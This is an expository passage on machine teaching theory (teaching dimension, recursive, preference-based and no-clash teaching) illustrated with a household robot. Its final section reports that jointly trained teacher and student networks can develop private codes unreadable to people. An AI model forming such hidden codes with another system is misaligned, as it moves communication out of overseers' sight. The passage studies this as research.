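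For some classes, a teacher also saves nothing even though asking is efficient. Suppose a lamp is wired to an unknown selection of 20 switches and lights when an odd number of the wired switches are on. There are 2²⁰ possible wirings, about a million. Any setting of the switches that eliminates some of the remaining wirings eliminates exactly half of them, whoever chooses it. An electrician who knows the wiring therefore needs 20 examples to teach it, the same as the number of questions a learner needs if it turns on one switch at a time. Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension is at most about log₂ of the size of the class if, for any two hypotheses in the class, the class also contains the hypothesis that is positive where exactly one of them is positive.

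### A learner that asks and a teacher who adds examples

Teaching and asking can also be combined. In *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, Wang, Singla and Chen (2021) study rounds in which the learner asks about an instance, and the teacher labels it and adds another labelled example. They prove that if the teacher may add any example, the smallest possible total number of labels, counting both the answers and the added examples, is between *T* and 2*T*, where *T* is the size of the smallest teaching set for the target.

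The lower limit holds because the questions and the added examples together form a teaching set, just as a complete set of answers does, and no teaching set has fewer than *T* examples. For the upper limit, the teacher ignores what the learner asks and presents the smallest teaching set, one example per round. This takes at most *T* rounds with two labels each, so the total is at most 2*T* labels, however badly the learner chooses its questions.

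The saving over asking alone has no limit. If exactly one of the 1,000 objects is off limits, a robot on its own may need 999 questions to find it. With help, the robot asks about the mug, and the owner replies that the mug is safe but the vase is not. Those two labels are enough, and they would still be enough in a warehouse with a million objects.

Wang and colleagues argue for the unlimited gap differently, using a bound they credit to Hanneke. Under that bound, a learner who only asks questions never needs more than log₂ *N* times the teacher's optimum for *N* hypotheses. This is wrong for the plain teaching dimension. With one forbidden object among 1,000, the bound would give about ten questions, but the learner may need 999. The bound has to use the extended teaching dimension, which also counts labellings outside the class. Their conclusion still holds, and the gap can be much larger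 than their argument implies.

The lemma also limits what a helper can do. If nothing in the house is off limits, *T* is 1,000, so the robot and the owner together still need at least 1,000 labels. The robot could ask 500 questions and the owner could give 500 examples, but the owner's knowledge doesn't reduce the total.

To use the fewest labels, a teacher may have to plan ahead. A greedy teacher, who always adds the example that eliminates the most hypotheses at that step, can use many more than necessary. Wang and colleagues consider teachers who may only add examples related to the learner's question, since the learner might find unrelated ones hard to interpret. In one of their constructions, with *m* hypotheses, the best teacher under this restriction finishes after four labels, while the greedy one needs all √*m* + 3 available points. They also find a case in which an unrestricted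 greedy teacher makes a learner that uses binary search need more labels than it would alone.

In their simulations, such failures depended mostly on how tightly the teacher's choice of examples was restricted. They tested greedy teachers on 200 artificial pictures of insects and 160 real pictures of butterflies and moths. A greedy teacher who could add any example gave the lowest average cost on both sets. Tightly restricted teachers usually left the learner worse off than with no teacher, because the examples they added mostly repeated what the learner's own questions had revealed.

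### What the teacher has to know

All these savings require the teacher to know the target, the class of hypotheses the learner considers, and the rule the learner uses to draw a conclusion from examples. Zhu and colleagues list the last two as assumptions of the classic theory, in which the teacher knows which hypotheses the learner starts with and that it keeps every hypothesis consistent with the examples.

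Under the face-value rule, the teacher needs to know that the learner will discard inconsistent hypotheses, but not how it guesses in the meantime. Knowing which hypotheses the learner considers matters much more. If a teacher shows that point 637,203 is negative and point 637,204 is positive, a learner that considers only thresholds has one hypothesis left, but a learner that also considers intervals has 362,797, because the positive stretch could end at any point from 637,204 onward. A teacher who wrongly assumes the smaller class will therefore stop too early, even if the examples are correct and the learner reasons correctly.

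Zhu and colleagues suggest that a teacher who is unsure about the learner show it a few examples, ask it to label a new item, and use the answer to work out how it learns. The learner can also help a human teacher, since people don't reliably choose the best examples without guidance. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a machine that is about to learn an unknown threshold uses a made-up one to explain what a good teaching set looks like. It tells the teacher that a threshold of 0.3 can be taught with a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31.

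## What changes when the learner knows it is being taught?

When a learner knows that a helpful teacher chose its examples, it can consider what the teacher would have shown if a different hypothesis were the target. This is how the cleaning robot could conclude from one safe mug that nothing in the house is off limits.

This reasoning also shortens the lesson about vacuuming. Its two positive examples differ only in the window and the radio, which leaves eight possible rules. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) discuss a case just like it in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*. They presume that most people would pick the rule that requires the other three features to be as they are in the examples, because a helpful teacher would not have kept a feature constant unless it mattered.

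This reasoning can easily become circular. What the teacher would have shown for another hypothesis depends on how the learner would have interpreted it, which depends on what the learner expects of the teacher. Theorists avoid this by starting from ordinary teaching sets, which work even if the learner assumes nothing about the teacher.

### Counting the examples, then looking at which ones they are

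In Balbach's 2008 model, the learner takes into account how many examples it gets. It knows the size of every hypothesis's smallest teaching set and that the teacher never shows more examples than necessary. An owner with one object to protect needs one example, so a robot that receives two can conclude that nothing is off limits. Teaching that hypothesis now takes two examples instead of 1,000. The teacher can then use the smaller sets, the learner can update the sizes it expects, and they repeat this until the sizes stop changing.

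Counting can't reduce the number of examples needed to one here, because every hypothesis needs at least one, so the learner can't rule any out from the count alone after a single example. Counting also does little for rules made of conditions. If the robot with five features also considers the rule "never vacuum", that rule takes 32 examples to teach without counting and 7 with it. All the other rules take as many as before.

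Zilles and colleagues let the learner consider which examples it received. They shorten each smallest teaching set to its smallest part that doesn't also occur in another hypothesis's set, then repeat the process with the shortened sets. Before shortening, the set for "nothing is off limits" contains all 1,000 objects labelled safe, and the set for the vase contains only the vase. "The mug is safe" occurs only in the first set, so that example is enough to teach "nothing is off limits". This measure, called the subset teaching dimension, is 1 for this class and 2 for rules made of conditions, regardless of the number of features.

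The subset model has two odd properties. One is that ruling out a hypothesis in advance can make teaching harder. Suppose the robot knows that either one or two of the 1,000 objects are off limits. An owner who wants to protect only the vase has to label the other 999 objects as safe. If the robot also thinks it possible that nothing is off limits, two examples are enough for every target. Zilles and colleagues' explanation is that a cooperative teacher picks examples that separate the target from the hypotheses most similar to it. Once one of those hypotheses is gone, the learner may no longer recognise why an example was chosen.

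A true but unplanned example can also confuse the learner. For example, a threshold on three points can have its positives begin at point 1, 2 or 3, or nowhere. In the subset model, "point 1 is negative" can stand for the threshold at 2, and "point 3 is positive" can stand for the threshold at 3. Both statements are true of both thresholds, so a learner that hears both can't tell which threshold the teacher meant.

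### Teaching the easiest hypotheses first

Zilles and colleagues also propose a recursive model that has neither problem. The teacher and the learner each carry out the same calculation on the class before the lesson:

1. Find the smallest teaching set for every hypothesis.
2. Give the hypotheses with the smallest sets those sets as their lessons, and remove them from the class.
3. Work out new teaching sets for the remaining hypotheses, which no longer have to rule out the ones already removed.
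4. Repeat until no hypothesis is left.

The recursive teaching dimension, or RTD, is the size of the largest lesson. Let *C*₀ be the whole class, let *C*₁ be what remains after one removal, and so on, and let TS(*c*, *C*ₜ) be the size of the smallest set that separates *c* from everything else in *C*ₜ. Then

RTD(*C*) = the maximum over all stages *t* of the smallest TS(*c*, *C*ₜ) among the hypotheses *c* in *C*ₜ

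In the house with at most one forbidden object, each of the 1,000 hypotheses that forbid an object needs one example, and the hypothesis that forbids nothing needs 1,000. The calculation removes the 1,000 easy hypotheses together, which leaves only the hypothesis that forbids nothing, and identifying it now takes no examples. The largest lesson has one example, so the RTD is 1, compared with a teaching dimension of 1,000. The owner points at the forbidden object, such as the vase, or stays silent if nothing is forbidden.

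The robot can learn from the teacher's silence only if it knows that the lesson is over. In the model, the teacher gives all the examples in one batch, so the learner can tell an empty batch from a lesson that hasn't started.

The learner picks the hypothesis that stayed in the class longest among those that fit the examples. This is always the target, because its lesson rules out every other hypothesis that was still in the class when the target was removed. Any other hypothesis that fits the lesson must have been removed earlier.

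The learner can dismiss such a rival because the teacher would have shown a different example if the rival were true. The rival was removed from the class while the target was still in it, so the rival's lesson had to include an example that contradicts the target. The learner never received that example, because every example it received is true of the target. Further correct examples don't change this conclusion, since they can only rule out more rivals.

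For the vacuuming rules, the calculation first removes "always vacuum", which the teacher can identify with two positive examples that differ in every feature. It then removes the rules with one condition, then those with two, and so on. When it reaches a three-condition rule, all the rules with fewer conditions are gone. The teacher can show two positive examples that agree on the rule's three conditions and differ on everything else. These examples fit only rules built from some or all of those conditions, and the three-condition rule is the only one of these still in the class. A rule with all five conditions needs one example, and "never vacuum" comes last and needs none.

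The vacuuming lesson therefore needs only its two positive examples, not the three negative ones. The RTD of this kind of class is 2 for any number of features, whereas a learner who takes the examples at face value needs more of them with each added feature.

Removing the easiest hypotheses first gives the smallest possible RTD. Suppose that at some stage every remaining hypothesis needs at least *k* examples. Any other order must also remove one of these hypotheses before the rest. All the others are still in the class at that point, so teaching it also takes at least *k* examples.

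The model doesn't reduce the number of examples when all the hypotheses are equally hard to teach. For the lamp wired to an unknown selection of 20 switches, every wiring needs 20 examples. All the wirings are therefore removed from the class in the same round, and the RTD is 20, the same as the teaching dimension.

### Choosing the preferred hypothesis

The removals in the recursive model matter only because they order the hypotheses, since the learner always picks the one removed last. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) starts from the order itself. The teacher and learner agree beforehand on an order of preference among hypotheses, and the learner chooses its favorite among those that fit the examples. The teacher's examples then have to rule out only the hypotheses that the learner doesn't rank below the target. The preference-based teaching dimension, or PBTD,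 is the number of examples the hardest target needs under the best possible order.

For intervals, a good order puts smaller ones ahead of larger ones that contain them. To teach the interval from 400,000 to 600,000 on a row of a million points, the teacher shows that its two end points are positive. About 160 billion intervals contain both points, but the learner chooses the target because it lies inside all the others. A face-value learner would also need two negative examples.

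Gao and colleagues extend this to boxes in any number of dimensions. Two positive examples at opposite corners are enough to teach a box, while a learner that doesn't know it is being taught needs 2 + 2*d* examples. If the class also contains the empty interval, which made intervals take so many questions to learn by asking, that hypothesis needs no examples because it is smaller than all the others.

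PBTD and RTD are equal for every finite class because each model can be turned into the other. The recursive model gives a preference if the learner prefers hypotheses that are removed later. In the other direction, the first hypothesis to remove is one that the learner doesn't prefer over any other. Its examples have to rule out every other hypothesis, so they form an ordinary teaching set. Once it is removed, the same is true of a least preferred hypothesis among those that remain. Repeating this gives an order of removal in which no hypothesis needs more examples than it did under the preference. The argument needs a preference order without cycles, as *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) points out in its definition, and a least preferred hypothesis to start from, which a finite class always has.

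Infinite classes may have no such starting point. Gao and colleagues consider hypotheses that label every number from 0 to *a* as positive, where *a* can be any number below 1. If the learner prefers smaller values of *a*, the teacher only has to show that *a* is positive. But no hypothesis in this class has a finite teaching set, since ruling out all the slightly larger values would take infinitely many negative examples ever closer to *a*. The recursive calculation can't remove even a first hypothesis with finitely many examples, so the RTD is infinite while the PBTD is 1.

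The gap is also infinite for flat boundaries. Their PBTD is at most 6 in any number of dimensions, and boundaries through the origin need at most two examples. In three dimensions, Gao and colleagues' method for boundaries through the origin can be pictured on a globe. Each place on the globe stands for a direction a boundary can face, and the learner finds out from each example which side of some great circle the target is on. The learner prefers places nearer to a pole. The teacher's first example shows which hemisphere the target is in. If it is the northern one, the second example uses the great circle whose northernmost point is the target, and shows that the target isn't on the side with the north pole. The target is then the northernmost place that fits both examples, so the learner picks it.

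A comparison between two table settings also gives information about a boundary through the origin in the space of reward weights, so in principle two comparisons could teach a robot the relative weights of any number of features exactly. But the teacher would have to find settings whose features differ by exactly the right amounts, and the robot would need a preference that has nothing to do with table settings. Nearly all of the information would come from the choice of comparison rather than its label, so the method looks more like a private code than a lesson.

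### How RTD compares with the VC dimension

A recursive teacher never needs more than log₂ *N* examples for a class of *N* hypotheses, because at every stage some remaining hypothesis has a teaching set that small. The teacher can find one by picking a point on which the hypotheses disagree, keeping those that give it the rarer label, and repeating until one is left. Each step removes at least half of the hypotheses. By counting, an active learner needs at least log₂ *N* questions in the worst case, so a recursive teacher never needs more examples than an active learner needs questions. A face-value teacher has no such guarantee, as the example of the owner with nothing to protect shows.

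The VC dimension often gives a better bound on the recursive teaching dimension (RTD). Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014) showed in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* that the RTD is at most the VC dimension for many natural classes, including those in which the overlap of any two hypotheses is also a hypothesis. Intervals, with the empty interval included, form such a class. The RTD equals the VC dimension when a class contains as many hypotheses as its VC dimension allows.

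It is an open problem whether the RTD of every finite class is at most a fixed constant times its VC dimension. Removing hypotheses never increases the VC dimension, so a bound on the easiest hypothesis to teach in any class applies at every stage of the recursive calculation. The problem is therefore the same as the open question, discussed in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, about the easiest hypothesis to teach.

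For a class of VC dimension *d*, Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, proved that the RTD is at most on the order of *d* · 2ᵈ · log log *N*. This was the first general improvement on log₂ *N*, though it still depended on the size of the class. Chen, Cheng and Tang then removed the log log *N* factor. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, replaced the exponential bound with a quadratic one:

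RTD(*C*) ≤ 39.3752*d*² − 3.6330*d*

Hu and colleagues use the fact that a class of VC dimension *d* can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings of a set whose size is several times *d*. They build a set of about 4.7*d* points, one point at a time. Each new point can add a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of points so far, so the total is quadratic in *d*. A linear bound would require each point to add no more than a fixed number of examples, which they see as the main obstacle for their method.

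The constants are far from tight. For VC dimension 2, the formula gives an upper bound of about 150 examples, but Chen and colleagues had already shown that no such class needs more than 6, and the most any is known to need is 3.

Hu and colleagues, citing Doliwa and colleagues, credit the smallest class that needs 3 to Warmuth. It has ten hypotheses on five points arranged in a ring. Five hypotheses label two neighbouring points positive and the rest negative. The other five also label the point opposite those neighbours positive.

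The VC dimension of this class is 2. Any two points can take all four combinations of labels, but no three can take all eight, because three points in a row are never all positive and any other three are never all negative.

The RTD is 3. Whichever two points the teacher shows, and whatever their labels, at least two of the ten hypotheses fit. The smallest teaching set for each hypothesis therefore has three examples. No hypothesis is easier to teach than the others, so there is none to remove first, and knowing about the teacher doesn't help the learner.

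In this class the RTD is one and a half times the VC dimension. Using software that searches for solutions to logical constraints, Chen and colleagues found classes where the ratio is 5/3, which Hu and colleagues report as the highest known. Disproving the linear bound would take a series of classes whose ratio grows without limit. Combining small classes by pairing their hypotheses doesn't produce such a series, because the combined class's VC dimension equals the sum of the original VC dimensions, and its RTD is at most the sum of the original RTDs. Hu and colleagues also found that a large class drawn at random almost always has an RTD below its VC dimension, so a counterexample would have to be unusual.

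*RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* still listed the problem as unsolved in 2025, and no solution seems to have appeared since. The paper confirmed the linear bound for hypotheses that mark a connected part of a graph, and for those that mark one vertex and some of its neighbours. In both cases the RTD is equal to the VC dimension or one less. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) added a bound of 2*d* + 2 for certain ways of dividing a graph in two.

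Progress may also come from work on sample compression, which aims to keep a few examples from a labelled sample and recover the other labels from them. For intervals, the leftmost and rightmost positive points are enough, much as a preference-based teacher shows the two ends. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that on the order of *d*² log² *d* examples, plus a little extra information, suffice for any class. The best earlier bound that didn't depend on the sample size was exponential in *d*. The method also relies on a shared order, since both sides pick the first hypothesis in a fixed list that fits a given set of labels. Cai and colleagues report that a system of AI agents found the result autonomously. Whether a number of examples linear in *d* is enough is also an open question.

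### What the teacher and the learner have to share

The four examples that teach an interval at face value work on any learner that discards contradicted hypotheses. The two end points work only on a learner that prefers smaller intervals. A learner that prefers larger ones would choose the whole row after seeing the same two examples, and would mislabel 799,999 of the million points. A teacher who knew of this preference could instead use three examples, one positive point inside the interval and the two negative points just outside it.

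PBTD counts the examples needed under the best preference order for the class, but many learners already have their own order. *The teaching complexity of erasing pattern languages with bounded variable frequency* (2019) mentions learning algorithms that favour the hypothesis with the shortest description in some language. A teacher who knows that the learner favours short descriptions, but doesn't know which language it uses, can still get the order wrong.

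The recursive model requires less agreement. Zilles and colleagues stress that the teacher and learner never have to agree on an order, because each can work it out from the class. But both have to start from the same class, since the order depends on which hypotheses it contains. For the vacuuming rules, the learner ends up choosing the narrowest rule that fits. If every rule in the class is replaced by its opposite, the same calculation leads the learner to choose the broadest.

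Each side must also know that the other is following the model. Suppose the owner has never heard of recursive teaching and plans to label the objects in the house one by one, starting with the mug. A robot that takes labels at face value would wait for the other 999. A robot that assumes a recursive teacher would take the first label to mean that nothing is off limits, and might move the vase before the owner labels it.

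## When does teaching become a private code, and how can codes be ruled out?

A teacher and a learner who agree beforehand how to read examples can greatly shorten a lesson. In the extreme case, what the examples show doesn't matter, because the learner only uses them as a code for the target.

### One example that teaches anything

The lamp wired to an unknown selection of 20 switches takes 20 examples to teach, even if the learner knows about recursive teaching. But if the electrician and the learner agree that the electrician will turn on exactly the wired switches, the learner can read the wiring off the panel after one example. Taken at face value, that example rules out only about half of the roughly one million possible wirings. The learner gets the rest from the electrician's choice of setting, and the agreement would work even if the learner couldn't see whether the lamp was on.

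*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* generalizes the numbering scheme in which instance *i* stands for hypothesis *i*. If there are fewer instances than hypotheses, the teacher and the learner can number groups of instances instead. A house with 1,000 objects contains 499,500 pairs of objects, so two examples could identify any of nearly half a million hypotheses. The number of examples then depends only on how many hypotheses there are, not on how hard any of them is to learn.

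Zilles and colleagues count a prior agreement on how to encode hypotheses in examples as a coding trick if it depends on the particular class. They add that such agreements are difficult in practice because a human teacher may not represent a concept the way the machine does, so the two may have no common list of concepts to number.

Goldman and Kearns ruled out codes by requiring the examples to work on every consistent learner. This requirement also rules out every saving that comes from the learner knowing about the teacher, such as teaching an interval by its two end points. Later theorists therefore wanted a test that would reject the electrician's code but accept the end points.

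### Goldman and Mathias's criterion

The test that most of them adopted comes from Goldman and Mathias (1996). A teacher and a learner are collusion-free, in their sense, if two conditions hold for every target:

- All the teacher's examples are true of the target.
- The learner picks the target when it gets those examples, and still picks it when it gets any further examples that are true of the target.

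Zilles and colleagues describe the second condition as protection against a third party who may add extra correct examples to the lesson. The learner can't treat the absence of a correct example as a signal, because the third party might add it.

The electrician's code fails this test. The lamp lights only when an odd number of the switches wired to it are on. If it is wired to switches 1 and 2, the electrician turns on only those two, and the lamp stays dark. Suppose the third party adds another correct example, in which only switches 3 and 4 are on and the lamp is again dark. A lamp wired to switches 3 and 4 would also stay dark in both settings, and the electrician would have used the second setting to teach it. A learner that receives both examples can't tell which one the electrician chose.

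The end points of an interval pass the test. Any further correct example either confirms that a point inside the interval belongs to it, which the learner already believes, or rules out a larger interval that the learner had already set aside. Ordinary teaching sets, Balbach's model, recursive teaching and preference-based teaching all pass for every class. The subset model doesn't, because two correct examples of a threshold could each stand for a different threshold.

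### The shortest lessons the criterion allows

Each of these models added assumptions that made lessons shorter. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* studies how short lessons can get if Goldman and Mathias's criterion is the only restriction.

Suppose the teacher has fixed a lesson for every hypothesis. Two hypotheses clash if each is consistent with the other's lesson. The paper proves that a collusion-free learner exists for these lessons exactly when no two hypotheses clash.

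A clash makes such a learner impossible. Suppose hypotheses *a* and *b* clash, and the learner receives both lessons together. Every example is true of *a*, and the examples include the lesson for *a*, so the criterion requires the learner to pick *a*. By the same reasoning it must pick *b*, but it can't pick both.

If no two hypotheses clash, a learner can be collusion-free by looking for a hypothesis that fits all the examples it receives and whose whole lesson is among them. The target always qualifies, since the learner has received its lesson and perhaps some further true examples. No other hypothesis can also qualify. If *a* and *b* both did, they would both fit all the examples, including each other's lessons, so they would clash.

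The no-clash teaching dimension, or NCTD, is the number of examples in the largest lesson when the lessons are chosen to make that number as small as possible without a clash:

NCTD(*C*) = the minimum, over all non-clashing choices of lessons for *C*, of the size of the largest lesson

By the theorem, no collusion-free scheme can use fewer examples than non-clashing teaching for any class. NCTD is therefore never larger than PBTD, which is never larger than the teaching dimension. Non-clashing teaching can need fewer examples because its requirement is weaker. An ordinary teaching set must contradict every other hypothesis in the class, while a non-clashing scheme only requires that, for each pair of hypotheses, the lesson for at least one contradicts the other.

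### Two conventions for one class

The paper's smallest illustration is a class of four hypotheses arranged in a cycle. There are four instances, and each hypothesis marks two neighbouring ones positive, with instance 4 next to instance 1. The instances could be the seasons, for a greenhouse that needs heating in two consecutive seasons. Its owner can teach the schedule to a robot with a single example by naming the first heated season, or equally well by naming the last:

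| Heated seasons | Lesson if the owner names the first | Lesson if the owner names the last |
|---|---|---|
| spring and summer | spring | summer |
| summer and autumn | summer | autumn |
| autumn and winter | autumn | winter |
| winter and spring | winter | spring |

If the owner names the first season of each schedule, the lesson for spring and summer is "heat in spring", which is also true of winter and spring. But the lesson for winter and spring is "heat in winter", which is false of spring and summer, so the two schedules don't clash. The other pairs work the same way, so NCTD is 1.

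The teaching dimension is 2, because the label of any single season fits two schedules. All four schedules are equally hard to teach, so the RTD is also 2. A preference order can't help either. To understand the one-example lessons, the robot would have to prefer spring–summer to winter–spring when it hears "spring", winter–spring to autumn–winter when it hears "winter", autumn–winter to summer–autumn when it hears "autumn", and summer–autumn to spring–summer when it hears "summer". These preferences form a cycle, which preference-based teaching forbids.

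Both conventions in the table are collusion-free, but if the owner uses one and the robot uses the other, the robot gets every schedule wrong. An owner who wants heating in autumn and winter says "autumn", and a robot that takes this to be the last season heats in summer and autumn. If the owner adds that spring needs no heating, the robot keeps the same schedule, because that is true of both schedules. The criterion ensures that extra examples don't mislead a learner that shares the teacher's convention, but it doesn't provide a way to choose a convention or detect a mismatch.

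If the owner may point only to heated seasons, these are the only two schemes that use one example per schedule. If the owner may also point to unheated seasons, there are 32. An owner who isn't sure which scheme the robot expects can point to both heated seasons, which takes one more example but needs no convention.

### Codes that pass the test

People might settle on "first" or "last" because seasons have an order, but other collusion-free schemes have no such natural basis. Suppose a mug and a vase can each be safe or off limits, independently of each other. The owner and the robot could agree that if the owner labels the mug, the vase has the same label, and if the owner labels the vase, the mug has the opposite label. "The mug is safe" would then mean that both are safe, and "the vase is safe" would also mean that the mug is off limits.

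*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* gives this scheme in abstract form. The scheme is collusion-free because the only further example is the label of the other object, which confirms what the robot has already concluded. But the mug's label is no evidence about the vase, so the robot learns about one of the objects from a code.

Ten independent objects make five such pairs, so five examples can identify any of the 1,024 possible labellings. Recursive and preference-based teaching need all ten. In general, NCTD for *m* independent objects is *m*/2, rounded up. No collusion-free scheme can use fewer. If two labellings differ on a single object, only that object can tell them apart, so it must appear in the lesson for at least one of them. Each labelling differs from *m* others in this way, and each difference requires an example in at least one of the two lessons, so the average lesson has at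 least *m*/2 examples.

Even the original numbering trick passes the no-clash test for some classes. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (Simon, 2022) considers *n* players who each play every other player once, with no draws. Hypothesis *j* marks player *j* and everyone *j* beat as positive, and its lesson is the single example "player *j* is positive". The lesson for another player *i* is true of hypothesis *j* only if *j* beat *i*. Then *i* didn't beat *j*, so the lesson for *j* is false of hypothesis *i*. No two hypotheses clash, therefore, whatever the match results.

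If the player with the lower number always wins, hypothesis *j* marks *j* and every later player. This is the class of thresholds. The lesson for each hypothesis is its first positive point, and any learner that prefers a shorter positive stretch can identify the hypothesis from it. If coin flips decide the matches, the same rule produces lessons that no such preference explains. Simon proves that for large *n*, nearly all classes of this kind have an RTD of at least about log₂ *n* − 2 log₂ log₂(2*n*), less a small constant. For a million players, the exact formula gives at least 7 examples, while the numbering scheme still needs one. Since RTD never exceeds log₂ of the number of hypotheses, the gap for large *n* is close to the largest possible.

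With one example per lesson, a code on *n* instances has at most 2*n* messages, because each instance can appear with either label. Simon shows that adding the opposite of every hypothesis to a tournament class gives a class of 2*n* hypotheses, each still teachable from one example without a clash. A collusion-free scheme can therefore use every message available to a pure code. This is impossible with longer lessons. By Simon's bound, a class can use at most about 97% of the possible messages with two examples per lesson, and at most 67% with ten.

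*The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Ganian, Khazaliya and colleagues, 2025) calls Goldman and Mathias's criterion the "gold standard" for ensuring that the learner can't cheat, for instance through a hidden channel. The mug and vase examples suggest that this description is too strong. The criterion guarantees that true examples never mislead a learner that knows the scheme, and many codes guarantee this too.

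### Tests that change the description instead

Other tests keep the examples unchanged and alter how the teacher or the learner describes the class. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) summarises two. Angluin and Kriķis (1997) give the teacher and the student incompatible hypothesis spaces, so a code that refers to "hypothesis 17" has nothing to refer to in the student's space. Ott and Stephan (2002) require the student to learn the original concepts and every version of them that a primitive recursive operator produces. Such an operator rewrites the concepts systematically, using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. A code that exploits an accidental feature of one class is unlikely to survive all these rewritings.

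Zilles and colleagues propose a test that is easier to apply. Reordering the instances or hypotheses, or swapping positive and negative labels on any of the instances, changes only the notation of the class, so the lessons should also stay the same apart from notation. A code based on numbering fails this test because it depends on the order of the instances or hypotheses.

The one-example lessons for the greenhouse fail too. Swapping spring with summer and autumn with winter leaves the schedule "spring and summer" and the class as a whole unchanged, but turns the lesson "spring" into "summer". The pattern of labels therefore gives no reason to prefer spring to summer as the lesson for this schedule. If both were acceptable, "summer" would be an equally good lesson for "summer and autumn", and the robot couldn't tell the two schedules apart. The mug-and-vase code fails for a similar reason,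 because swapping the two objects leaves "both are safe" unchanged but changes its lesson.

Applied strictly, the test also rejects some teachers who use no private code. A face-value teacher can teach "spring and summer" by showing either the two heated seasons or the two unheated ones. Swapping the notation can turn one lesson into the other, so a teacher who always shows the heated seasons technically depends on the notation. Zilles and colleagues still count ordinary teaching as passing. An arbitrary choice matters only when the learner has to know which way the teacher chose, and here the learner reaches the same answer from either lesson.

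A teaching method can pass either kind of test and fail the other. The greenhouse lessons pass Goldman and Mathias's test but fail the test of notation. The subset model passes the test of notation, since teacher and learner both work out the lessons from the class by a general rule, but it fails Goldman and Mathias's test because extra true examples can confuse its learner. Zilles and colleagues defend the model by arguing that a learner with a human teacher can reasonably assume the teacher chose almost every example for a purpose.

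That defence suits a lesson with a clear beginning and end. But a household robot would see many true examples that nobody meant as a lesson, such as its owner picking up a mug to drink from it. If the robot treated each example as chosen, it would need the protection that Goldman and Mathias's criterion gives. It would also need the other kind of protection, because its owner has never seen its list of hypotheses. Recursive teaching offers both, but it requires longer lessons for classes such as the greenhouse schedules.

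### Is NCTD ever larger than the VC dimension?

NCTD is also of interest beyond ruling out codes, because it is the smallest collusion-free measure. Some classes have an RTD above their VC dimension, but no class is known to have an NCTD above it, so NCTD might never exceed the VC dimension. If so, the VC dimension, which governs learning from random examples, would also limit how many examples a teacher needs.

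The quadratic bound on RTD also applies to NCTD, since NCTD is never larger. For the same reason, any class whose NCTD exceeds its VC dimension must also have an RTD that exceeds it. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* reports checking the classes known from the literature to have such an RTD, and in every case NCTD was no larger than the VC dimension. In Warmuth's class, the NCTD and the VC dimension are both 2, although the RTD is 3. One scheme achieves this as follows. If the target marks only two neighbouring points, the teacher shows both. If it also marks the point opposite them, the teacher shows that point and the neighbour that comes first clockwise. Choosing the anticlockwise neighbour would work equally well, so saving an example depends on a convention, as it does for the greenhouse.

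Liu and Li (2026) claim to settle the question for all finite classes in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*. For a class of VC dimension *d*, they look for labelled sets of *d* points that each fit only one hypothesis, and use each set as the lesson for its hypothesis. They then remove the hypotheses that have lessons and repeat the search among the rest. The lessons can't clash, because each one contradicts every other hypothesis that was still in the class when the lesson was chosen.

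Their second lemma, which claims that such a set exists at every stage, is false. If it were true, some remaining hypothesis would always have a teaching set of at most *d* examples, and the RTD of every finite class would be at most its VC dimension. Warmuth's class is a counterexample. Every labelled pair of points in it fits at least two of the ten hypotheses, so with *d* = 2 the procedure can't take its first step.

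Liu and Li argue that if every labelled set of *d* points fitted two or more hypotheses, the VC dimension would have to be at least *d* + 1. This inference requires a single additional point that splits every one of those groups of hypotheses, but in Warmuth's class different pairs need different third points. The procedure happens to succeed on the paper's worked example, a class of ten hypotheses on four points. The proof doesn't establish their conclusion, though the conclusion may still be correct, since Warmuth's class satisfies it.

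Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, describe the general question as still open and don't mention Liu and Li's claim. They settle it for classes whose hypotheses are the closed neighbourhoods of all the points in a planar graph. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and it is planar if it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The closed neighbourhood of a point is that point and all the points joined to it. Two examples are always enough for these classes, and some of them need two. This confirms the conjecture for this family, since classes of VC dimension 1 never need more than one example.

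Their proof builds the lessons in small groups. If some point *u* is joined to at most four others, the neighbourhoods of *u* and those others make at most five hypotheses. Khazaliya and Kuske prove that any class of up to five hypotheses can be taught without a clash using one example each. They add "*u* is positive" to each of these lessons. No neighbourhood outside the group contains *u*, so this example separates the group from all the others. They then set the group aside and continue with the rest of the graph. If every point has at least five neighbours, planarity guarantees a point with exactly five whose surroundings are structured so that one example each is again enough.

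The previous best bound for planar graphs was 5, from *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026). If the teacher may show only positive examples, the bound has fallen from 7 to 4, and some graphs need 4. These arguments depend on the graph being planar. Bhore and colleagues point out that any finite class can be turned into a set of closed neighbourhoods in some graph. The construction adds a new point for each hypothesis, joins it to the instances that the hypothesis marks positive, and joins all the new points to one another. Answering the question for neighbourhoods in all graphs would therefore answer it for every finite class.

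NCTD is hard to compute. Khazaliya and Kuske prove that deciding whether it is at most 1 is NP-complete for sets of closed neighbourhoods in planar graphs, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. By comparison, *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* notes that a computer can check whether the RTD is 1 in time proportional to the size of the class. The difficulty of computing NCTD is a further obstacle to using the shortest lessons in practice. A teacher and a learner who work separately may each be unable to find a shortest scheme, and if both succeed, they may find different ones.

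### Codes between trained networks

A private code can appear without anyone designing it. Milli and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks in which a teacher chose examples and a student guessed the concept. In joint training, both networks adjust at the same time to reduce the student's errors, and nothing in that process favours examples a person would recognise. As the researchers put it, the teacher could encode "dog" as a picture of a giraffe if the student learned to decode it that way. The teacher networks didn't have to show true examples, so a jointly trained pair could break even the first of Goldman and Mathias's conditions.

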